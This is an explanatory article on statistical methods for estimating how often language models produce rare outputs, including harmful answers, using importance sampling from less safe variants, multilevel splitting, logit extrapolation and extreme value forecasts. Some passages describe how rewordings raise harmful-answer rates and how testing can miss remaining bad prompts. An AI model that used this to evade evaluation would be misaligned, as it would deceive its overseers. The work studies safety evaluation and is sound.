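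The substitution can distort the tail of the distribution, which is the part that matters for rare outputs. Suppose a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After a ReLU, the mean is about 0.40 and the standard deviation about 0.58. The input exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000, and so does the output, because the ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. But a Gaussian with the output's mean and standard deviation exceeds 4 only about three or four times in ten billion, which underestimates the tail probability by a factor of about 90,000. The error usually shrinks when the next layer adds up many such neurons, because sums of many roughly independent quantities tend towards a Gaussian, but this tendency is weakest in the far tail. Hilton reports that when the Center's researchers fitted Gaussians to the logits of small language models, the fit was poor in the tails.

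A more flexible family of distributions might not solve the problem. Matching the mean and covariance gives the best Gaussian according to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. Since that measure is an average, it depends mostly on how well the approximation fits typical inputs. The Center gives the example of a "lethality" feature inside a model, which might reveal a lot about the chance of catastrophe but be almost useless for describing everyday behaviour. If an approximation is chosen for how well it describes everyday behaviour, it could leave that feature out.

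The Center considers the whole layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed, for two further reasons. One is that it doesn't keep track of how a network computed each number. Suppose $h$ is a complicated function that returns 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. One layer computes $h(x)$ and passes it on together with $x$. The next layer computes $h(x)$ again and checks whether the two results agree. They always do, but a simple distribution can't represent the link between $x$ and $h(x)$, so the procedure treats the two results as independent and gives them a 50% chance of agreeing. If an unwanted output occurred whenever thirty such checks passed, each with an unrelated function, it would occur every time, but the procedure would estimate its probability as $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion.

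The other problem concerns activations that no real input could produce. Suppose half the functions in some class always return 0, the other half return 1 for exactly one of $N$ inputs, and nobody can efficiently tell which half a given function belongs to. A sensible estimate of how often the function returns 1 is $1/(2N)$. If a procedure allows only possible activations, it can't produce this estimate without putting some probability on the one special input, which nobody can find, so it has to estimate 0. A procedure that allows impossible combinations can produce $1/(2N)$, but for a network that checks its own work, it will predict that some of the checks fail when they never do. The Center suggests tracking summary quantities such as means and covariances directly, without requiring that any actual distribution could have produced them.

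### Deduction and the matching sampling principle

Methods like these are deductive, or "mechanistic" in the Center's vocabulary. They derive an estimate from how the network works, while sampling is inductive and assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The Center brings out the difference with a function that takes $n$ bits and returns 0 or 1. Suppose a simple analysis of its structure suggests that it returns 0 on average, but it returns 1 on each of the hundred inputs that somebody tries. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A deductive estimator gives

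$$\frac{100}{2^n},$$

because it knows the answer for those hundred inputs and has found no structural reason to expect the others to be similar. For $n = 20$, that is about 0.0001.

If the function really always returns 1, the deductive answer is absurd. The Center replies that there must then be a short explanation of why it always returns 1, and that the estimator can give the right answer once someone supplies this explanation. By this demanding standard, ten thousand clean tests of a language model would be evidence about only those ten thousand prompts, and confidence about all the others would have to come from an explanation. Most people would instead take a hundred 1s in a row as strong evidence that the simple analysis had missed something, and they are right to do so until they have a better analysis.

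The Center's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, deduction never has to do worse than sampling. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, and let $x$ be a random input whose effect on the output we want to average. The network also takes a second random input $c$, the context. According to the principle, every type of network has an estimator $G$ such that, for any weights, there is an explanation $\pi$ about as long as the weights or shorter, with which $G$ satisfies

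$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

for every tolerance $\varepsilon$. The right-hand side is the average squared error from running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs, and $G$ may take no longer than that many runs would, up to a constant factor. It must also be mechanistic, a word the Center hasn't formally defined. The context is there to prevent cheating. Without it, the explanation could simply state the answer, whereas a short explanation can't list the answers for every possible context.

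The principle is that a good explanation exists, which doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. A second version adds that an algorithm running alongside training could build the explanation in about the time training takes. That might double the cost of producing a model, which the Center considers a small expense if it prevents a catastrophe.

An estimator that only matched the accuracy of sampling wouldn't be much use for rare outputs. With $N$ runs and an output of probability $p$, sampling has an average squared error of about $p/N$. Always answering zero has a squared error of $p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below $1/N$. For $N = 100{,}000$ and $p = 10^{-9}$, the two errors are $10^{-14}$ and $10^{-18}$, so an estimator could meet the required standard for this output by declaring it impossible. The Center expects that an estimator that can match sampling on every network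 will do far better on networks with a lot of internal structure, including trained ones. The estimator would help distinguish a rate of $10^{-9}$ from one of $10^{-20}$ only if that expectation is correct.

### A result for wide random networks

The Center has met its standard for one class of untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. These simple networks alternate between multiplying by a matrix and applying a function such as the ReLU to each number. A layer with $n$ numbers has width $n$. Wu and colleagues tried to calculate each network's average output on Gaussian noise without running the network.

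The method extends the Gaussian procedure by tracking cumulants, quantities that describe a distribution's shape, from layer to layer up to some order $K$. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. All the higher ones are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the activations depart from a Gaussian distribution. A straightforward version fails because the covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's variance does not. Stopping at order $K$ then leaves an error that remains however wide the network is. With corrections for cumulants that include the same neuron more than once, the mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows.

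Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their fastest method takes time proportional to only $n/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the width $n$ grows, that the activation functions are polynomials, and that $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^2$ but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. The guarantee holds only on average over random networks, so it doesn't cover deliberately chosen weights.

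On ReLU networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of these estimation methods were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, measured in arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they were roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, they were worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the methods often take longer to run than sampling, because the researchers did not seriously try to optimise them for the hardware.

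The results for rare events are more relevant here. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, so the average output became the probability that it did. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that much computation is useless for probabilities well below one in 5,695. The new method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and sampling would need roughly six million runs to match that. The new method beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695. At least in this setting, then, one can estimate the probability of an event that feasible tests would almost certainly miss.

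### The distance to a trained language model

Random networks are the easy case for this method because their activations stay close to Gaussian. The Alignment Research Center explains that in a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become much more important, and the algorithm would need some kind of advice about which ones to track. That advice would have to change with every step of training, and nobody has yet worked out how to do this. The theorems also assume Gaussian inputs, while the prompts people send to a chatbot follow no known formula. Researchers also don't yet know how to match the performance of sampling on very deep random networks, and large language models have dozens of layers. The Alignment Research Center's public contest to improve its estimators also concerns random networks. In Wu and Hilton's tests on small trained language models, the best sampling-based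 methods did better than methods based on activations.

*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by the Center's executive director, says the programme depends on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which the director rates at less than even. The director gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. As an example of how little anyone can deduce about current models, the essay notes that GPT-5.6 solves simple randomly generated mathematics problems at a high rate, but that the only way to find this rate is to run the model and count. Researchers who can't yet derive the frequency of such common behaviour are a long way from deriving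 the frequency of something a model does once in a billion uses.

Other interpretability researchers have shifted towards more immediate goals. For years, Anthropic's team mainly tried to understand its models' mechanisms completely by breaking them down into understandable parts. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons were practical, as the team increasingly has to investigate misbehaviour by its models and is concerned that reading their outputs and written reasoning will become a less reliable way to catch problems. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

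These shifts mean less work on the kind of complete account that could justify "never", but they aren't direct evidence against the Center's programme. Interpretability teams look for explanations that people can understand. The Center would instead have a computer search for an explanation, and would accept one as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, provided that an algorithm could use it to calculate probabilities.

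In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier researchers misread the evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. Even if this is right, understanding most neurons isn't enough to establish that an output is very rare. An account that correctly describes a model's behaviour on 99.9% of prompts leaves one prompt in a thousand unexplained, and an output with a rate of $10^{-9}$ could come entirely from those prompts.

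## Estimating a rare output by making it more common

Someone who can't derive an output's rate from a network's weights may still be able to measure it by running the model under conditions that make the output common, then correcting for the change. The correction can be exact, but choosing the conditions requires guessing where the output comes from. If the guess is wrong, the estimate can be zero even though the output does occur.

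### Importance sampling

Let $P(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ under the input distribution, and let $C(x)$ equal 1 if the model's answer to $x$ is the output in question and 0 otherwise. The output's rate $p$ is the sum of $P(x)\,C(x)$ over all prompts. In importance sampling, the tester draws prompts from a different distribution $Q$, called the proposal, under which the output is more common. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

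$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,C(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,C(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over prompts drawn from $Q$. The tester therefore draws $n$ prompts from $Q$, gives each one a weight of $P(x)/Q(x)$ if it produces the output and zero if it doesn't, and averages the weights. If $Q$ gives some probability to every prompt that can produce the output, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true rate. The same algebra works for a fixed prompt if $x$ stands for an answer instead.

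Suppose a model switches into Welsh only if a prompt contains a Welsh address, a quoted email and an unfinished sentence. Each feature appears in 1% of prompts, independently of the others, so the rate is one in a million. A tester who suspects these features writes prompts in which each one appears half the time. An eighth of the prompts then have all three, and each of those has a weight of

$$\left(\frac{0.01}{0.5}\right)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-6}.$$

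If 131 of 1,000 such prompts produce Welsh, the estimate is $0.131 \times 8 \times 10^{-6}$, or about $1.05 \times 10^{-6}$. The typical error is about 8%. Naive sampling would need about 140 million prompts to be as accurate.

An ideal proposal would draw only prompts that produce the output, in proportion to $P(x)$. Every weight would then equal $p$, so a single draw would give $p$ exactly. But building this proposal requires already knowing $p$ and which prompts produce the output, so in practice a proposal is a guess at the ideal one.

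Suppose the model also switches into Welsh whenever a prompt contains a certain product code, which appears in one prompt in 100,000. The true rate is then about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. The tester doesn't know about the code and leaves it at its natural frequency. In 99% of experiments with 1,000 prompts, the code never appears, so the estimate is still about one in a million, which is eleven times too low, and the estimated error is still 8%.

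If the product code were the only cause of the Welsh, 99% of experiments would give an estimate of exactly zero. The method is still unbiased, because the estimates from the other 1% are high enough on average to balance the zeros. A prompt with the code but none of the three suspected features has a weight of $(0.99/0.5)^3$, or about 7.8, which alone pushes the estimate to nearly 0.8%, about 700 times too high. The average over thousands of experiments would be right, but the tester runs only one.

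### Estimating the rate of a single token

Wu and Hilton compared four methods for estimating how often a language model gives a particular token the highest logit. They tested models with one, two and four layers on prompts from eight artificial distributions that drew each token independently, such as random hexadecimal characters, Spanish words, and "She screamed:" followed by capital letters. To find the true rates, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and distribution, and they generally picked 256 target tokens with rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for naive sampling to find most of the targets even once.

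Two of the methods use importance sampling. Independent token gradient importance sampling starts from ordinary prompts and uses the network's gradients to estimate how much each possible token, at each position, would raise the target's logit. It then makes the helpful tokens more common:

$$Q_i(x_i) \propto P_i(x_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right),$$

where $s_i(x_i)$ is the estimated contribution of token $x_i$ at position $i$, and the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the proposal favours such tokens. The program draws prompts from the new distribution, updates the scores and repeats. The built-in assumption is that each token makes its own separate contribution. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt match, no single token deserves a high score, and the method may miss the prompts that matter.

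Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling scores whole prompts instead. Its proposal favours prompts on which the target's logit $z_t$ is high:

$$Q(x) \propto P(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{z_t(x)}{T}\right).$$

The program can't sample from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through the space of prompts, changing one token at a time and using gradients to suggest replacements. A rule for accepting or rejecting each change ensures that the walk visits prompts in the right proportions in the long run. This method can handle matching tokens, but it relies on the target's logit rising along some path of small changes. There is no such path if the model behaves badly only when the prompt's hash equals a certain string.

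The other two methods work without finding a prompt that produces the target. Quadratic logit decomposition uses the model's final activations, from which its logits are computed. It splits each prompt's activations into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder. From 65,000 prompts, this makes about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that give the target the highest logit.

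This method again relies on the presumption of independence. If both parts contribute equally to the target, it needs only about $1/\sqrt{p}$ samples, or 10,000 for a rate of $10^{-8}$. If one part alone determines whether the target occurs, recombining them doesn't help. The split makes the two parts uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. For example, a number drawn symmetrically around zero is uncorrelated with its own square, even though it determines the square completely. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of the importance samplers. They concluded that the independence assumption limited its accuracy.

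The Gaussian logit difference method, a simple baseline, measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit on ordinary prompts. It treats this gap as normally distributed to estimate how often the target's logit would be the highest.

These are the average errors over the eight distributions, on a scale where lower is better:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
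| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent token gradient importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The top row stands in for naive sampling. Wu and Hilton think the random walk did best on the largest model because interactions between tokens matter more there. These scores are averages, however, and the results varied a lot with the type of prompt. On the four-layer model, the random walk did better on prompts that followed a simple "A for American, R for Return" pattern, scoring 0.55 against the independent-token method's 2.30. The independent-token method did better on Spanish words, scoring 1.66 against 2.19. A tester who didn't know the true rates would have had trouble telling which method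 to trust.

The ranking also depends on how the scoring treats estimates of zero, which were common. Wu and Hilton used the true rates to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, but nobody would have those rates in a real application. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates and used a corrected version of quadratic logit decomposition, which beat both importance samplers on average for all three models.

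### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method of their own, based on multilevel splitting. The idea is to reach a rare event through a series of less demanding ones. Let $s$ be the margin by which the target's logit exceeds the highest other logit, so the model outputs the target when $s$ is above zero. Choose levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, and let $L_0$ be minus infinity. Then

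$$\Pr(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

The program starts with 2,000 points and sets the first level so that 40% of them lie above it. It discards the rest and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again. It then moves every point at random, rejecting any move that falls below the level, and repeats the process with a higher level. Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.4. After 22 rounds the estimate is about $1.8 \times 10^{-9}$, although no single round involves an event rarer than a 40% chance.

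The method needs small random moves, which are hard to make in text because changing a single word can have a large effect. Parulekar and Liu's method therefore moves activations rather than prompts. Moving them in the right proportions requires an estimate of how likely each set of activations is, so the method uses a distribution fitted to the activations from 65,536 ordinary prompts. They call this distribution the activation prior, though it describes activations rather than anyone's beliefs about the output's rate. The result depends heavily on this distribution, because the method estimates how often the model would produce the target output if its activations followed the fitted distribution.

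They chose a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve with thicker tails. A setting called the degrees of freedom controls the thickness, and lower values mean thicker tails. With five degrees of freedom, the standard version exceeds 6 about once in 1,100 draws, while a standard Gaussian does so about once in a billion. To find out how much this matters, they varied the setting for 12 target tokens on the hexadecimal prompts, using the two-layer model:

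| Fitted distribution | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (the default) | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Gaussian | 92% |

With 12 tokens, 8% is one token and 92% is eleven. On two other kinds of prompt, the choice made little difference. A tester couldn't have known in advance which case applied, because ordinary prompts provide little information about the far tails. Parulekar and Liu chose the Student-t by testing on outputs with rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, rates that naive sampling can check. Using it for an output with a rate of $10^{-9}$ assumes that it also works for much rarer outputs.

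The default version also treats the activations' coordinates as independent after rescaling them. Replacing this assumption with a distribution in which extreme values tend to occur together removed the one remaining severe underestimate on the hexadecimal prompts. So the method still has the independence problem of quadratic logit decomposition, but the assumption is in one place, where a tester can change it. As in layer-by-layer activation modelling, some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any possible prompt.

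When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, multilevel splitting scored best on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. Its advantage was clearest for the rarest outputs, but their "true" rates are also the least certain. An output with a rate of $10^{-9}$ would appear only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, giving a typical error of 48%. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

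### Sampling harmful answers from a less safe variant

Single tokens are a convenient test case, but safety teams care about whole answers. Angell and colleagues fixed the prompt and estimated how often a model's randomly sampled answers to it would be harmful. They began with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test suite, without any tricks to get round the models' safety training. They compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1, and an automated judge decided which answers were harmful:

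| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A judge's false alarms could inflate the right-hand column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even for a perfectly safe model. But with Olmo-3-7B, the same judge flagged an answer for only 17.9% of requests. False alarms therefore can't explain most of Llama's 74% unless the judge makes many more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's. These models are small and older, so the percentages may not carry over to current ones.

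To avoid drawing 10,000 answers for every request, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with a less safe variant of the same model as the proposal. They sampled answers from the variant and weighted each harmful one by

$$\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{Q(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})},$$

where $P$ is the original model's probability and $Q$ is the variant's. The assumption is that the variant produces the same kinds of harmful answers as the original, only more often. If the original would give a harmful answer in an unusual form that the variant rarely uses, the estimate will probably leave it out.

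Long answers make the weights unstable, because each weight is a product over all the answer's tokens. If the variant makes each of 200 tokens just 5% more likely than the original model does, the answer's weight is about one in 17,000. A very unsafe variant produces plenty of harmful answers, but most have tiny weights, and a few with large weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore looked for a proposal close to the original model, partly by blending its probabilities with the variant's. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

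The estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around $10^{-4}$. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless questions. But the brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples per request, and the comparison left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the method's accuracy at rates far below $10^{-4}$. One of the estimates for Phi-4 was $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which is too low to check with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

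Two wordings of the same request may have very different rates. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without designing the rewordings to trick the models. The estimate of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ was for a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Phi-4's estimate for the worst rewording of that request was $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$, or 300 million times higher. Changing a few words raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimate for the same request from 0.0 to 0.14, or about one harmful answer in seven.

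Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, but ordinary sampling on 100 of the requests confirmed the general pattern. In 100 tries per wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings. Each estimate applies only to the exact wording tested, though Angell and colleagues also forecast risk over unseen prompts.

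*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that samples only from the original model. It periodically shifts effort towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the rare output. Weighted-ensemble methods generally copy a promising beginning and divide its weight among the copies, so that the total stays the same. For example, ten copies of a beginning with a weight of 0.01 would each get 0.001. Liu and colleagues report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on both small and large models. The method works best if the start of an answer gives some sign of how it will end, so it would probably help less with answers that stay harmless until the last sentence.

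### Extending a trend from the variant to the original

A 2026 method by Pernice and Aranguri, called Logit Path Extrapolation, also uses a less safe variant but doesn't reweight its answers. It creates a series of models between the variant and the original by mixing their logits at every token:

$$z(\alpha) = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{variant}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the mixed model is the variant, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the original model. The program measures how often the mixed models comply with a harmful request at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is fairly common. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate and extends it to $\alpha = 1$. If a model complied 10% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1% of the time at $\alpha = 0.6$, the extrapolated rate would fall tenfold with each further 0.1 and reach $10^{-6}$ at the original model.

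The straight line is an empirical pattern, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may fail in other settings. To see why it might hold, suppose a single choice between two tokens decides whether the model complies. The log-odds of compliance are then the difference between the two tokens' logits, which changes linearly with $\alpha$. When compliance is rare, the odds and the probability are nearly equal, so the log probability is also nearly linear in $\alpha$. When compliance is common, the line bends, which fits Pernice and Aranguri's decision to use only rates below 50%.

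The line can be badly wrong if the model can reach the same output by several routes. In the example above, suppose the model also complies once in 10,000 tries by a different route, whatever the value of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.6, these extra cases would barely change the measured rates, so the line would still give $10^{-6}$ for the original model. Its true rate would be about $10^{-4}$, a hundred times higher. The method therefore relies on the same route producing most of these outputs in both the less safe models and the original.

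Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with standard harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. They measured how well the estimates separated requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 runs from those it never complied with. The method did as well as naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs. However, a method can separate requests well even if all its estimates are ten times too low. The method also did better than importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri's version of importance sampling sampled directly from the variant, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to keep the proposal close to the original.

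If the program finds harmful answers at fewer than two values of $\alpha$, it can't fit a line, so it returns a default estimate of $10^{-6}$, which is purely a prior. This happened for fewer than 1% of requests.

### Measuring the error

An estimate of a tiny probability needs an error margin, which is harder to calculate than for a simple count. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, worked through the steps of making such an estimate for a small model that writes children's stories. They fixed one prompt and studied how often the continuation would have an extreme readability score, such as one suited to a university student. Their program repeatedly cut a story at a random point, rewrote the rest, and was more likely to keep the new version if the score moved in the desired direction. They ran the program with several strengths of preference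 for the desired scores, then reweighted and combined the results to estimate how common each score was. This method reached scores orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could with roughly the same number of generated tokens.

They threw away the first tenth of every run because each story depends on the one before, so the early stories might still reflect the run's starting point. They also started several runs for each setting and discarded the setting if the runs hadn't settled on similar results. To get a margin of error, they resampled whole runs rather than individual stories, because treating related stories as independent would have made the margin too narrow. They judged the margin relative to the estimate, since an error of one in a million is trivial for a rate of 1% but is a thousand times larger than a rate of one in a billion.

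Finally, they recalculated everything using only the first half of each run. For some of the most extreme scores, the change was nearly as large as the estimate itself. Dorman and colleagues concluded that these results were probably correct to within a factor of ten, but could change substantially with longer runs.

The gradual approach doesn't work directly for a yes-or-no property such as "harmful", because the score doesn't change as a text gets closer to being harmful. Dorman and colleagues suggest guiding the search with a smoother score, such as the number of words that suggest a text may be unsafe. This also assumes that harmful texts contain such words, so the search will tend to miss a dangerous answer written in bland language.

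Such a search may also find outputs that are nothing like what the tester had in mind. Many of the stories with extreme readability scores weren't sophisticated. One was about a friend named "Trurururu" and repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which made the words very long. Nobody would have written such a story for the training data, yet the model gave it a high probability compared with other texts of that kind. Someone who had ruled out high scores because the model had only seen simple stories would have been wrong, because long nonsense words also raise the score.

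Close agreement between repeated runs doesn't show that an estimate is accurate. Parulekar and Liu ran their splitting method five times for each of 264 target tokens. For a given token, the five estimates typically differed by no more than about 25%. But the errors varied from token to token by a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the prompts. At most 1.2% of this variation came from chance differences between runs. A margin of error based on repeated runs would have missed almost all of the variation, because every run used the same fitted distribution.

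### When the estimate is zero

Every target token in Wu and Hilton's benchmark had appeared in the reference runs, so every estimate of zero was wrong. Parulekar and Liu found that both importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens. This happened because the samplers were searching among the wrong prompts.

It is possible to work out what a zero proves if the tester makes no assumption about where the output might be. By the rule of three, if none of $n$ samples from the proposal $Q$ shows the output, its rate under $Q$ is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Its rate under the original distribution $P$ can be higher than that by a factor of up to the largest possible weight, so the bound is

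$$p \le \frac{3}{n} \times \max_x \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The largest weight can't be less than 1, because the probabilities in $P$ and $Q$ both add up to 1. A proposal that makes some prompts or answers more common has to make others rarer, and in the worst case the output is among those that became rarer. For example, if a tester draws half of 1,000 answers from the original model and half from a variant, no weight can exceed 2, and a clean result bounds the rate at 0.6%. A thousand clean answers from the original model alone would bound it at 0.3%. So without an assumption about where the output lies, clean tests with importance sampling are no stronger evidence than the same number of ordinary clean tests.

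Bayes' rule shows how much a zero is worth to someone who has such an assumption and partly trusts it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain fault, and the search returns zero. If the search would find the fault 90% of the time, the probability of a fault drops to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%.$$

If it would find the fault only 20% of the time, the probability drops to just 8.2%.

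The tester can roughly estimate the search's success rate by trying it on outputs with known rates. But those are usually outputs that ordinary sampling can find, and the search may find them more easily too. The success rate can also fall after the test. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower an importance sampler's estimate amounts to finding bad prompts and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. They add that protection against one search method generally carries over poorly to others. A developer who uses a search to fix a model and then repeats that search may therefore get an estimate of zero even if other prompts can still produce the output.

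## Extrapolating from near misses to deployment scale

When an output doesn't appear in a test, testers usually record only that. They can often also measure how close the model came to producing it, and a count of failures leaves out these near misses.

A tester tries two hypothetical models, A and B, on the same 1,000 random prompts, drawing one answer per prompt. On the worst of these prompts, the chance of producing the output is one in 10,000 for model A and $10^{-18}$ for model B. Both models will almost certainly pass, and the rule of three gives both the same upper bound, 0.3%. But anyone who knew the probabilities would trust model B far more.

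More realistic test prompts wouldn't reveal the difference. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often behaviours occur on prompts like those in real use, can't estimate the frequency of sufficiently rare behaviours precisely. Jones and colleagues instead measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour, and forecast the highest such probability among far more prompts than anyone has tested. For an exact text, a single run of the model gives this probability. For a class of outputs, the tester has to sample many answers to each prompt or use importance sampling.

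### How the largest value grows

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for the largest or smallest of many random quantities, such as the highest flood in a century. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is roughly a version of the central limit theorem for maxima instead of averages. Suppose we shift and rescale the maximum of $n$ independent draws as $n$ grows. If its distribution settles into a stable shape, that shape belongs to one of three families.

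The families differ in how the typical maximum changes when the number of draws increases tenfold. In the Fréchet family, which covers heavy-tailed distributions, it grows by a constant factor. In the reverse-Weibull family, which covers many quantities with a fixed upper limit, it slowly approaches that limit. The Gumbel family lies in between and includes the exponential and normal distributions. For an exponential distribution with an average of 1, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 to the typical maximum, so plotting that maximum against the logarithm of $n$ gives a straight line that is easy to extend to larger $n$.

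The theorem doesn't determine which family a model's scores belong to, or how many prompts are needed before the limit is a good approximation. Even within the Gumbel family, the line may not be straight at realistic sizes. For a normal distribution, one draw in 100 exceeds 2.33 standard deviations, one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09, and one in a million exceeds 4.75. A line through the values for 100 and 1,000 would put the one-in-a-million value at 5.38.

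### From ten scores to a forecast

Jones and colleagues assume a straight line and fit it as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each of the $m$ test prompts.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. A probability of $10^{-8}$ has a score of −2.91, $10^{-4}$ has −2.22 and 0.1 has −0.83.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate the survival function $S(\psi)$, the share of all prompts that score higher. The estimate for the $i$-th highest score is $i/(m+1)$.
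4. Fit the line $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$ to these ten points by least squares.
5. Find the score $Q(n)$ that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

Converting $Q(n)$ back gives a probability of $\exp(-e^{-Q(n)})$, which is the forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts. (The formula in the paper has $-b$ in place of $+b$, apparently a misprint, since it doesn't follow from the line.)

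On this scale, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the line for model A gives $10^{-8}$ for one prompt in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for one in 1,000, so that $a$ is about −3.32 and $b$ about −14.28. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase. For model B, suppose the line gives $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-18}$, so the exponent shrinks by only a tenth each time. With these invented numbers, the forecasts are:

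| Number of prompts | Worst prompt for model A | Worst prompt for model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.0001 | $10^{-18}$ |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | $6 \times 10^{-17}$ |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | $3 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| A million | 0.32 | $8 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| A billion | 0.87 | $3 \times 10^{-10}$ |

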